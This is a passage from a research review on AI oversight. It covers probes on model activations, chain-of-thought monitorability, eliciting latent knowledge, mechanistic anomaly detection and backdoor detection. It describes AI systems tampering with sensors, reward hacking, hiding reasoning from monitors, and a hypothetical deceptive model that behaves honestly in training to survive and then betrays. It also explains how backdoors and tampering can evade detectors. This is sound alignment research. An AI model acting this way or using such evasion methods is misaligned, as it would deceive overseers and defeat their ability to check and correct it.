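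Text alone can also predict correctness better than a probe. When Villuri and colleagues had the 4-billion-parameter model write its own conclusions, ten visible features of the text, such as length and completeness, predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.947, against 0.818 for a probe. The model tended to fail by writing fragments, which anyone could see. The result is little evidence that text features would catch fluent lies, which can't be recognized by their form.

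There is also some doubt about what such probes detect. Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained classifiers to predict from a question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. On standard tests, classifiers that used a different model's activations did about as well as those that used the model's own. They suspect this is because models tend to get the same questions right. If so, a probe may be measuring the question's difficulty rather than anything private to the model. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, found that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, so some false answers produce internal states much like those of true ones. A reward based on such a probe could favour confident recall over truth.

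These studies support a modest version of the premise. Activations often contain some information about correctness that outputs lack, but the amount varies widely by model and task, and better use of output probabilities can reduce it. The studies also tested factual questions, for which researchers had the correct answers. The two models at the start of this section differ in their motives, and developers have no comparable record of why a model in ordinary use behaved well. Evidence that probes can detect factual errors therefore only indirectly supports the hope that they can tell whether a model behaved well for the right reasons.

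### The declining value of visible reasoning

The best alternative to activations has been a model's written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitor read to catch coding agents that cheated. But *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and safety organisations, warned that the ability to monitor this reasoning might be fragile.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* found that models had little control over what their reasoning revealed. By November the company was less optimistic. Its *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they can control what they do write. Models that predict ordinary text better are also better at solving problems without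 written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase models' control over the reasoning they write. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reached a similar conclusion from its tests of unreleased models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some of them faster than the institute had expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out its working, solved mathematics problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes.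 The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. This result doesn't measure how often a model hides its reasoning in practice, but a model that doesn't need to write its reasoning down may leave nothing in the text for a monitor to find.

Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. The stage uses no monitor, so there is none for the model to learn to evade. The researchers first deliberately made three models' reasoning less informative, in one case by training against a monitor, and the new stage then made that reasoning easier to monitor. If this works on frontier models, developers could recover useful evidence from text before turning to activations.

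If a model's written reasoning stops being informative, both sides of the dispute gain an argument. Supporters of training on internal states can argue that a reward based on text will miss more and more of what the model computes. Critics can argue that, because activations lead to reasoning and then to behaviour, they would be the only upstream evidence left for checking a model trained on its behaviour. A developer who also trains on the activations risks making that evidence unreliable.

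## Training honesty by eliciting latent knowledge

Gekhman and colleagues could test for hidden knowledge because their questions had recorded answers, such as which company made a particular bus. Without such answers, developers have no labels for fitting a probe. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the research group Alignment Research Center (ARC), and tried to solve it theoretically. They wanted a training method that would make a model report its latent knowledge, meaning what it represents internally but may not say, even on questions developers cannot check.

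### The vault and the reporter

The main example in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is a vault that holds a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's sensors and actuators in combinations too complicated for the owner to follow. It relies on a network that takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, then predicts the footage that would follow. People judge which predicted videos look good, and a second model learns to imitate their judgments. The system then searches for the actions whose predicted video the second model rates highest.

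The search might choose actions that replace the diamond with a fake, or that make the camera show a safe diamond after a thief has taken the real one. The predicted video looks perfect, so the people judging it approve. But the predictor could hardly have forecast that video without modeling the interference with the camera, so its activations should contain some trace of the tampering.

Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Unlike a probe, which reads one fixed property, a reporter should be able to answer any question. To train it, developers would have a weak AI operate the vault, so that people can tell from the video what happened, including any clumsy attempts at tampering. The reporter would learn to match people's answers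 in these cases. Developers would hope that it still answers correctly when a stronger AI does things that people can't follow.

Two different reporters fit this training data. A direct translator finds the predictor's representation of the diamond's location and translates it into human terms. A human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to infer what a person who saw them would believe. The table shows how each would answer when asked whether the diamond is still there.

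| Situation | Truth | People's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | No | No | No | No |
| A thief tampers with the camera clumsily and takes it | No | No | No | No |
| A thief makes the camera show a flawless false image | No | None | No | Yes |

People label only the cases they understand, so the two reporters have the same loss. A mistaken label would favour the simulator, which would reproduce the mistake, over the translator, which would be penalised for answering correctly. Access to internal states therefore doesn't remove the problem of two models earning equal rewards, but only moves it to the reporter's training.

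Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In their example, an AI answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The developers see the same reports but have no measurement of sunshine, so the reward for an answer cannot depend directly on whether the sun shone. They call an agent robustly capable if its policy remains optimal however circumstances change. Such an agent stops relying on the wind readings, for example, once it learns that the instrument has jammed. An agent that gives whatever answers its evaluators would mark as correct can be just as robustly capable as an honest one. So a training method that judges agents only by their behaviour cannot guarantee an honest agent, even if it marks every training answer correctly.

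The theorem shows only that ordinary training can't guarantee an honest reporter, so it might still produce one most of the time. But anyone who wants a guarantee has to select for something besides behaviour, which supports the case for using internal states. Christiano and colleagues had already reached this view, and looked for ways to penalise a simulator for how it computes its answers.

### Attempts to penalise the simulator

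They worked by playing a game. One person proposes a training method, and another looks for a plausible case in which it produces a bad reporter. A single such case defeats the method, even if it seems unlikely, because they wanted something that would keep working however capable models became. Most of their proposals change the reporter's training loss to

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{answers}} + \lambda R,$$

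where $R$ measures some feature of the reporter other than its answers to individual questions. The translator and the simulator tie on the first term, so $R$ decides between them.

The simplest choice is for $R$ to penalise complexity. A simulator has to contain a whole model of how people understand the world, while a translator needs only a dictionary between the predictor's concepts and human ones. However, the length of that dictionary depends on the predictor. Finding the diamond is easy if the predictor represents the world as solid objects, but if it uses molecules, atoms or fields, each further layer makes the translation longer. The simulator stays the same size, because people's understanding of the world hasn't changed, so for a large enough predictor the simulator has the lower penalty.

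A penalty on computation time is more promising. The simulator has to reason through the human model to answer any question, whereas the translator can look up something the predictor has already worked out. But if the predictor has $10^{13}$ variables, looking something up may mean reading a great many of them, while the simulator's computation time again depends only on the human model. The penalty would work if the training questions required reasoning so hard that the simulator could never do it quickly. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that a clever dataset would achieve this, and they left the question for further research.

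Another penalty applies to reporters that depend on results the predictor computes late, because the simulator needs the predicted video, which comes last. This penalty can fail if a thief first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond whatever happens, and goes through with the theft only if nobody can detect it. Once the predictor has worked out the rigging, its results show what people will believe before they show whether the thief will take the diamond. A reporter that answers as soon as the predictor's results show what people will believe would report that the diamond is safe, even if the thief then takes it.

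Developers could also compare answers across many situations. Suppose the vault sometimes takes an innocent-looking step, such as reading the same memory location repeatedly, that often corrupts the camera. After this step, the predictor gives a 49 per cent chance of tampering and a 1 per cent chance that the vault really stops the thief, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. People who don't understand the step think tampering and a real defence are equally likely, at 1 per cent each. A simulator therefore gives the two explanations equal weight whenever the diamond looks safe. Across all cases, it reports tampering 25 per cent of the time and a real defence 25 per cent of the time, but almost never both together, whereas independent events with those frequencies would coincide about 6 per cent of the time. A translator reports 49 and 1 per cent without this pattern, so developers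 could penalise the pattern.

But a bad reporter could look for the correlations that reveal a simulator and adjust its answers to cancel them. Christiano and colleagues suspect that such a cheating strategy always exists and could sometimes take less computation than honest translation, though they describe their argument as far from conclusive.

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for better approaches to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and $274,000 in awards. One prize went to the idea of penalising reporters whose answers change abruptly. Suppose a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera, a little faster on each attempt. Once the thief is fast enough to put it up between two frames, a simulator abruptly switches from reporting a theft to reporting that all is well, while a translator keeps reporting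 the theft. To use this penalty, developers would have to define what counts as a small change in the predictor's state. If the predictor stores facts as sentences, adding "not" is a small change that reverses the meaning, so an honest translator's answers would also change abruptly.

These counterexamples show that a penalty can fail, but not that it would fail on the models developers actually build. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution is possible at perhaps 50 per cent. If Christiano and colleagues had to act with little preparation, they would train many reporters with different penalties and data, and treat an action as suspect if any one reported tampering. A reporter that fails will probably do so by repeating what a person would believe, so a single report of tampering deserves more trust than a majority reporting none. This reasoning fails if training has encouraged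 any of the reporters to raise false alarms.

Mechanistic anomaly detection is another way to pursue the same goal. It looks for predictions that arise for unusual reasons, without translating those reasons into human terms.

### The reporter as a source of reward

With a working reporter, people would judge each plan by its predicted video and the reporter's answers. A plan that protects the diamond and a plan that rigs the camera may lead to identical videos. If the reporter is honest, the first plan scores 1 and the second scores 0, but if it is a simulator, both score 1 and the system is as likely to rig the camera as before.

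Christiano and colleagues describe a more general version with a deliberately silly example. Suppose the most efficient way to train very intelligent systems is to reward them for making delicious cakes, scored from 1 to 10. Eventually such a system seizes power and forces people to give every cake a 10. To avoid this, developers would try, without training such a system, to obtain the knowledge it would have acquired, and use a reporter to translate that knowledge into human concepts. People with AI assistance would then score predicted futures by whether humans stay safe and keep their options open. Developers would train a reward model to imitate these scores and use it to train a new AI, or they could use the scores directly as the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning. Zvi's rule against training on an interpretability technique would forbid this plan, because the reporter's whole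 purpose is to supply a training signal.

Optimisation against the reporter could bring back concealment, a problem Christiano and colleagues mostly set aside. They say they do not engage with "Goodharting", the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once something optimises it. This is partly because they use a worst-case standard. They want a reward they "would be happy for an AI to maximize", and a reporter that always passed on what the predictor knew would leave little to exploit. But any reporter that developers could train today would make mistakes.

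Suppose the system considers a million plans, of which 1,000 rig the camera, and the reporter misses 1 per cent of those. About ten of these plans get past it. If a rigged camera produces a slightly better-looking video than real protection does, the search will choose one of the ten. A more thorough search makes the problem worse, because it finds more of the plans that the reporter misjudges.

This is semantic evasion, the only kind that can help the search as long as the reporter's answers never affect the predictor's weights. The same is true for a probe on a frozen copy and for the new AI in the cake example, whose reward comes from a separate model of the world. However, Christiano and colleagues note that the problem applies almost unchanged to an agent that gains its knowledge through reinforcement learning. If developers rewarded such an agent according to a reporter that reads the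 agent's activations, both kinds of evasion could increase its reward.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* acknowledges that a flawless reward would not be enough, since a policy that seeks power only after deployment could also earn a high reward. It says that solving the reporter problem would probably help, because in both cases training has to favor an honest policy over another with the same loss.

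### Consistency-based probes and quirky models

Experiments on latent knowledge have used much simpler readers than a reporter that can answer any question. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues looked for a direction in a model's activations that tracks truth. They used no human labels, so training had no human judgments for a simulator to imitate. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) explains their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), and subjects it to harder tests.

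CCS turns each claim into two prompts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No", and records the activations at the last token of each. It subtracts the average of each group, so that the probe doesn't simply detect which word came last. The probe gives probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ that the two versions are true, and training minimises

$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a claim and its denial. The second term penalises the probe for giving 0.5 to both. On ten datasets, CCS was more accurate than asking the model directly.

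But properties other than truth also make this loss zero. Suppose a character in the prompt has an opinion on every claim, and the probe sets $p^+ = 1$ and $p^- = 0$ when the character agrees with the claim, and the reverse when the character disagrees. Both terms are then zero whether or not the character is right. Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that CCS can in practice find a character's opinion instead of the truth. Agreement with what a typical person would believe also makes the loss zero, so a probe could become a human simulator even without human labels.

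Canavan and colleagues tested a range of methods on three kinds of difficulty. The first was a conspicuous property unrelated to truth. They paired a correct and an incorrect solution to each maths problem and gave one, chosen at random, extra punctuation or a character's approval. They also tested whether the methods could classify political statements as factually correct or incorrect, but most sorted them by political leaning instead. The second was unbalanced data. For example, they fitted detectors of malicious computer commands on sets in which 50, 99 or 100 per cent of the commands were safe. The third was a mix of maths and political value judgments, where a good method should have been unsure about the value judgments.

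No method did reliably well on any of the three. One method trained a probe on statements that one number is larger than another and then applied it to harder questions, which is close to the plan of training a reporter on easy cases. Combining several predictors, which is similar to the many-reporter approach, helped only partly.

In 2023, Alex Mallen and colleagues tested whether probes can recover knowledge that contradicts a model's answers. They fine-tuned "quirky" models to make systematic errors in certain contexts, such as when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. According to *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026), their probes in the middle layers often found the correct knowledge regardless of the model's output. This resembles the vault example on a small scale, because the output is wrong but the activations still contain the truth. However, the researchers had planted the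 errors by fine-tuning models that already knew the answers, which may have made the truth unusually easy to find. Later researchers trained "secret-keeper" models that use a secret word but deny knowing it when asked.

The studies by Burns, Mallen and Canavan only measured how well probes could elicit a language model's knowledge. None used the probe outputs to train a language model, so they could not test whether the knowledge would remain readable if those outputs were used as a reward.

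### Eliciting honesty from censored models

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies dishonesty that no researcher had planted. Chinese developers train their models to censor politically sensitive topics. Qwen3 models often give false accounts of the Tiananmen protests or Falun Gong but occasionally answer correctly, which suggests they have learned the facts.

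The researchers had another model write 80 questions on each of 12 sensitive topics, and Qwen3-32B answered every question five times. They kept the 100 questions with the least accurate answers, using ten to tune their methods and 90 to test them. For ground truth, they sampled 20 answers to each question from an uncensored model and extracted over 1,500 facts. They kept a fact only if it appeared at least three times and a different model confirmed it.

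Three methods most reliably made the answers more truthful. The first removes the usual chat format and has the model continue text. In one version, the text quotes a censored AI's reply and then introduces an unbiased AI, whose reply the model writes. The second puts 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions in the prompt. The third fine-tunes the model on general examples of honesty. The strongest methods also worked on larger models such as DeepSeek-R1, but no method eliminated false answers.

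The researchers detected lies by asking the censored model whether its own answer was true, which worked nearly as well as asking an uncensored model. Linear probes trained on unrelated data were about as accurate and took less compute to run.

This result weakens the argument that developers need internal states, because asking the model worked about as well as reading its activations. Censorship training had taught the model to give false answers, but apparently not to defend them when questioned. Questioning may not work on a model whose training also rewards it for standing by its lies. The researchers also favored questions that the model sometimes answered truthfully over ones it always refused, so the knowledge may have been unusually easy to elicit.

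The fine-tuning in this study did change the model that gives the answers, but it used no signal from the model's internal states. The model was trained on honest replies to instructions that encouraged deception and on confessions of earlier deception, all on topics unrelated to the censored ones.

Researchers have also trained a much larger model on knowledge elicited from a pretrained one. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a search for labels that are logically consistent and that the pretrained model can predict from one another. An assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet and trained with such labels instead of human ones performed about as well as its human-supervised counterpart. This shows that elicited knowledge can replace human supervision in a frontier model, but the labels come from output probabilities, not activations, so the experiment does not show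 whether reading activations would improve the method. Because the method relies on consistency, it may also pick out some other prominent property instead of truth, as CCS does.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) also aims to train the policy itself. During training, it conditions the model on the quality of the oversight, which varies. When the model is used, it is asked for answers that an ideal evaluator would approve. If the training signal depends only on answers, the theorem of Friedl and colleagues applies too. The model could learn to satisfy an evaluator who is harder to fool than any used in training but who still makes mistakes.

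### Training models to explain their own internals

In the vault example, people can't label the hard cases because they don't know what happened. Interpretability tools partly get around this by letting researchers measure facts about a network's computation that no one could guess from its text. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) trained models to state such facts in words, using the measurements as the correct answers.

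The researchers asked three kinds of question, mainly about Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The first kind was about features, which are directions in the activations that respond to particular content, such as names of cities. An automated tool had already described thousands of these features by finding the description that best predicted when each was active. The second kind was about activation patching, in which researchers replace part of the model's activations on one prompt with activations from another. For example, they might run "Paris is the capital of" with some activations taken from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer had to predict whether the output would change, and to what. The third kind was about whether the model would have answered a multiple-choice question differently without a hint.

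For a question $q$ about a target model $\mathcal{M}$, a measurement procedure $T$ produces the correct explanation, and the explainer $\mathcal{E}$ learns by minimising

$$-\mathbb{E}_q\left[\log p_{\mathcal{E}}\big(T(\mathcal{M}, q) \mid q\big)\right].$$

A reporter that predicted what people believe would do badly on these questions, because people don't know what will happen when someone swaps a vector in one of the network's layers. The labels for these questions can therefore distinguish a translator from a human simulator, which people's labels in the vault could not.

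The trained explainers generalised to new features. With 0.8 per cent of the training data, they matched a method that looks up the most similar feature with a known description. The model also generally explained its own features better than other models did, even when those models were more capable. This advantage was weaker on the questions about hints. Qwen explained better than Llama overall, though it still explained itself better than it explained Llama.

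Li and colleagues call this advantage privileged access. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) objects that it follows from the architecture, because a model already works in its own representational space while a different model has to learn the mapping, and so the result is no evidence of introspection in the psychological sense. The objection matters little for oversight, since a developer can use an accurate explanation from any model. Training does seem necessary, however. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) similarly reports that, without further training, models can sometimes describe behaviours they learned in fine-tuning, but not reliably. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains a second persona inside the model, with access to the model's internal states, to reveal what the model knows.

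The quality of the explanations also depends on the tools that produce the training labels. A patching experiment records what the network did, so its labels are correct by construction. A feature description is only the best summary an automated method found, and an explainer trained on such summaries could learn to imitate the tool's mistakes, much as a human simulator imitates people's. Predicting the effect of a patch is also very different from answering whether someone has tampered with a camera, and the experiments don't test whether training on the first kind of question makes a model more honest about the second.

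Li and colleagues used internal measurements to train a language model, the explainer, to describe a target model. They changed only the explainer and kept the target fixed, so the target's activations were never under pressure to change. Even when both started as the same model, the explainer learned to describe its earlier self. To train honesty, developers would also have to reward a model when its statements match what the tools find in its own current activations. The model could then raise its reward either by describing its computation accurately or by altering the computation until the tools agreed with what it was already saying. None of the experiments described here used such a reward, although Cundy and Gleave came closer by using lie detectors in labelling.

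## Training on mechanistic anomaly detection

In mechanistic anomaly detection, developers collect results that look good and that they trust, and find out what inside the model produces them. They then flag any new result that looks good for a different internal reason. This method doesn't need a reporter to translate the model's knowledge into human terms. Paul Christiano set out the idea in November 2022 in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which describes joint work with Mark Xu.

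### The normal reason for a good result

Suppose a model predicts what several cameras in the diamond's vault will show over the next hour. The developers have a trusted set of situations in which the diamond appears safe and really is. In these situations, the predictions follow a very specific pattern. Millions of pixels form a diamond, the cameras agree from different angles, and the diamond looks the same from one frame to the next. Some mechanism in the weights has to produce this pattern. For example, the model may represent light reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms.

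The developers then consider a new plan for which the model also predicts a safe-looking diamond, and check whether the same mechanism explains the prediction. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same only because the thief copied the diamond's appearance. If the thief rigs the cameras, the picture no longer depends on light from the vault. The usual mechanism doesn't explain the prediction in either case, so the developers flag the plan. They can do this without knowing what the thief did or having seen tampering before.

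Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for inputs that the model handles in an unusual way, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for inputs that are themselves unusual. Let $f(x)$ measure some property of the model's output on input $x$, such as how safe the diamond looks, and let $\mathbb{E}[f]$ be its average on the trusted set. For a new input $x^*$, the detector must determine how much of the difference $f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$ comes from the mechanisms that also explain the variation on trusted data.

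A real model will have many such mechanisms, and a little tampering may have slipped into the trusted set. ARC handles this with a simplified case in which $N$ separate reasons can make the diamond look safe, and reason $k$ does so with probability $p_k$ on the trusted set. The developers don't know which reasons are bad, but if they prepared the set carefully, they may believe that the bad ones make up less than a small share $\varepsilon$ of the total. Any set of reasons $S$ for which

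$$\sum_{k \in S} p_k \;\ge\; (1-\varepsilon)\sum_{k=1}^{N} p_k$$

might then contain all the good ones. A new case passes only if every such set accounts for it. The table applies this rule to invented shares, with $\varepsilon$ at 0.1 per cent.

| Why the diamond looks safe | Share of trusted cases | Can $S$ leave this reason out? | New case of this type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 90% | No | Passes |
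| The lock stops a thief | 9.94% | No | Passes |
| An alarm scares a thief away | 0.05% | Yes | Flagged |
| Someone tampers with the cameras | 0.01% | Yes | Flagged |
| The AI uses a defence it has just invented | 0% | Yes | Flagged |

The rule flags the tampering even though the trusted set contains some tampering. It also flags the alarm, which is harmless but rare. Lowering $\varepsilon$ to 0.03 per cent would stop the rule from flagging the alarm but not the tampering, and ARC considers false positives of this type manageable. But the rule flags the newly invented defence whatever the value of $\varepsilon$.

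### What counts as an explanation

To apply this rule, developers would need a list of the mechanisms inside a network and how much each contributes. Nobody can write such a list yet, but ARC hopes to derive one from the weights using heuristic arguments. A heuristic argument estimates a quantity by assuming that its parts are independent unless someone has pointed out a connection. It is weaker than a proof, and a better argument can overturn it.

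*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an overview by one of ARC's researchers, illustrates this with prime numbers. A whole number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score of the numbers up to $2^{30}$. If 600 of 1,000 checked numbers score +1, sampling gives an estimate of 0.2, because it assumes that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones. A heuristic estimate starts from 0, since there is no obvious reason for either score to be more common. Each checked number then changes only its own contribution, so the estimate becomes $200/2^{30}$, or about 0.0000002.

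ARC calls such estimates mechanistic because they don't depend on unseen behaviour resembling behaviour already seen. This is useful with a model that may behave well only during tests. When a heuristic estimate is badly wrong, ARC expects the network to contain some structure the estimate left out. An explanation would identify that structure, such as whatever makes the predicted camera pictures agree.

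By 2026, ARC's main results concerned networks with random weights. One algorithm takes the weights of a multilayer perceptron, a simple type of network, and estimates the network's average output on random inputs. Averaged over random weights, it is more efficient than running the network on sampled inputs. The talk *Low probability estimation* describes ARC's move to such networks and its matching sampling principle, a conjecture that a mechanistic method can estimate at least as well as sampling. ARC has opened a public contest to improve its estimates for random networks.

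Trained networks are harder because training gives them structure. According to ARC's overview, ARC's researchers don't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of using that structure to improve an estimate. Anomaly detection is even less developed. The overview reports that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that it is mostly on hold while ARC studies why models get a low loss.

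Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives the group about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. Those goals include automatically finding explanations for trained models. He thinks good explanations very likely exist, but he puts the chance that finding them is not much harder than training the network below 50 per cent. ARC has recently spent little time on defining losses by the causes of good results, because it may be unable to find explanations at all.

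### Rewarding only the normal route

ARC intends to use its methods in training, in two ways that Zvi's rule would forbid. The overview describes flagging deception and reward hacking, then training against the flags. *Returning to ARC* describes using explanations to define a better loss function.

In reinforcement learning, the simplest version would replace the reward $R(y)$ for an episode $y$ with

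$$R'(y) = \begin{cases} R(y) & \text{if } a(y) \le \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $a(y)$ is the anomaly score and $\tau$ is a threshold. An episode then earns a reward only if the result looks good and the model reached it by a normal route. Developers could also screen out flagged episodes. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, suggest that dropping a fixed percentage of the most suspicious episodes might be enough. They would turn the policy itself into a predictor of the measurements and run the detector on that. This would give the detector access to whatever the policy has learned, but it would also expose the detector to representation evasion.

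Developers need labelled examples of a specific behaviour, such as lying, to penalise it, and a probe trained on those examples may miss forms of lying unlike them. An anomaly detector needs only trusted examples of good behaviour, so it could catch a form of cheating that nobody has thought of. However, it also biases training against anything new, even when it is good.

Suppose 1,000 episodes pass every visible check, 100 by tampering, 450 by familiar honest methods and 450 by new honest methods. If the detector flags 90 per cent of the tampering episodes, 10 per cent of the episodes that used familiar honest methods and 80 per cent of those that used new ones, the 505 unflagged episodes keep their reward. Tampering falls from 10 to 2 per cent of the rewarded episodes, but new honest methods also fall, from 45 to 18 per cent. Over a long run, this would teach the model to avoid the inventive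 solutions that make reinforcement learning worthwhile.

ARC suggests using two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond, to tell a new defence from tampering. If the defence works, both readings look right because the diamond is there, which is also why they agree in the trusted cases. If a thief tampers with both sensors, each reading looks right for a different reason. The detector looks for an explanation that covers each reading separately but accounts for as little as possible of their agreement. When the defence has worked, any such explanation has to include the diamond being safe, which also accounts for the agreement. The detector flags tampering because an explanation can cover both readings there and leave their agreement unexplained. ARC set this idea aside until it knows more about how its explanations will work.

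Developers also need a trusted set that contains no tampering. Roger and colleagues propose taking it from early in training, when the model imitates human demonstrations and people can still follow what it does. But as reinforcement learning changes the policy, even honest episodes will look less like these examples and cause false alarms. Adding recent episodes to the trusted set would reduce the false alarms, but any undetected tampering in those episodes would then count as normal.

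Detecting anomalies is harder if the model was already deceptive when developers collected the trusted set. ARC imagines a video predictor that secretly wants to produce paperclips. It predicts honestly during training to survive, then later gives false predictions to help a robot rebellion. On trusted data, its decision to be honest stays fixed and its predictions vary with its beliefs. During the rebellion, they vary with its strategy, and ARC hopes to catch this change. But in both periods the model does whatever produces the most paperclips. A detector that treats this as the normal reason for the predictions will miss the betrayal, while one that uses a much narrower reason may flag ordinary new situations.

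### Bad ends by normal-looking steps

A policy would have little room to evade a detector that had a complete explanation of the normal route. ARC argues that it may be impossible to steal the diamond while the camera shows it for the normal reason, and that any action that did achieve this could plausibly be defined as not stealing. Practical detectors don't have complete explanations and mostly check whether activations look typical, so a policy could learn to tamper in a way that produces typical activations.

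Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give a small example, found by Thomas Read, of a harmful computation made entirely of normal-looking steps. A circuit receives $n$ yes/no inputs and should answer yes exactly when the last two are yes. A sabotaged version starts with $s_1 = x_1$, computes

$$s_k = (s_{k-1} \text{ or } (x_n \text{ and } x_k)) \text{ and } x_k$$

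for $k = 2, \dots, n-1$, and outputs $s_{n-1}$. If $x_n$ is yes, each step just copies $x_k$, and the answer is correct. If $x_n$ is no, the steps together check whether all the other inputs are yes, and if so the circuit wrongly answers yes. With 30 inputs, this happens on about one random input in a billion. Yet on random inputs, every gate receives each possible combination of values at least one time in eight. A detector that looked for unusual activity at individual gates would find nothing, although rewriting the formula would expose the rare check.

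The same paper analyses detection as a game. An attacker chooses a function $f$ and a distribution of inputs, then receives a trigger $x^*$ drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker must produce a backdoored function $f^*$ that gives a different answer from $f$ on the trigger but differs from it on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The defender receives, with equal probability, either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to tell which. When the game is applied to AI, $f$ is a cooperative model and $f^*$ is a deceptive one that behaves the same on nearly all of its training inputs.

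With unlimited computing time, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which functions of the given type can produce every possible pattern of answers. The symbol $\Theta$ means that the chance of losing grows in proportion to $d\,\varepsilon$. The defender therefore does well when the backdoor affects few inputs compared with how flexible the functions are. One winning strategy is to learn several new functions from samples of the given function's behaviour, and let them vote on the suspect input. Each sample is small enough that it probably contains no input on which the backdoor changes the answer, so the new functions usually lack the backdoor.

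A defender with limited computing time can still detect backdoors if the class of functions is easy to learn. But no efficient method works in general for polynomial-size circuits, a class broad enough to include most practical programs. This result assumes that one-way functions exist and that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it came from.

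Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes/no branches, are much easier to defend when inputs are uniformly random. The defender only has to count the branches the suspect input passes through. A backdoor that affects very few inputs has to lie deep in the tree, where random inputs rarely reach. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, fewer than one random input in 1,000 passes through 20 or more branches. This defence works even when the attacker knows the detection method and designs a backdoor to evade it. That is encouraging for training on internal states, because it shows that optimisation doesn't defeat every detector. However, neural networks are far more complicated than small decision trees, and training doesn't force a model to work with a randomly chosen trigger.

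Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the construction in their impossibility proof but could well produce networks that are obfuscated in a looser sense. Developers have one advantage over the defender in the game: they can observe the whole training process. In the proof's construction, a defender who had the original secret key could easily find the trigger. ARC therefore plans to record new structure as training adds it to the weights, rather than try to recover it all from the finished model.

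### Tests on tampered measurements and quirky models

Experiments so far have used much simpler detectors than the explanations ARC wants. In 2023, Roger and colleagues built four text datasets in which several measurements could all look good without the desired result. In one, short Python programs put a diamond in a vault and let a robber and a protector act on it. Three checks then measured the vault's shine, its hardness and whether its printed description mentioned a diamond. Tampering could mean adding a hard rock or rewriting the function that prints the description. The training data had 5,000 trusted programs without tampering and 20,000 others, of which 10 per cent passed all three checks with no diamond in the vault.

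Researchers fine-tuned models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters to predict sensor measurements, then tried to separate real successes from those faked by tampering, without labelled examples of successful tampering. Their most promising method used failed attempts, in which tampering fooled some checks but not others and left contradictory readings. They trained a probe to tell contradictory readings from consistent ones, hoping it would also respond to tampering that fooled every check. One weakness is that the method can't tell an AI that tampers with the sensors from one that protects them against somebody else's tampering.

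| Dataset | What the detector had to decide | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Whether the diamond is still there | Four methods beat simple baselines |
| Generated stories | Whether an AI in a story really made its profit target | The probe for failed tampering did best, but was far from perfect |
| Text properties | Whether a text met a condition that should trigger certain edits | The same probe beat the baselines, but did worse than one trained on true labels |
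| Function correctness | Whether code that passed its tests was correct | No method beat the baselines |

The last dataset most resembles the reward hacking that developers already see, so the failure there is discouraging. But ordinary buggy code also passes some tests and fails others, so contradictory results in this dataset are weak evidence of tampering. Roger and colleagues were unsure whether the failure came from a real limit of their methods or from an unrealistic dataset.

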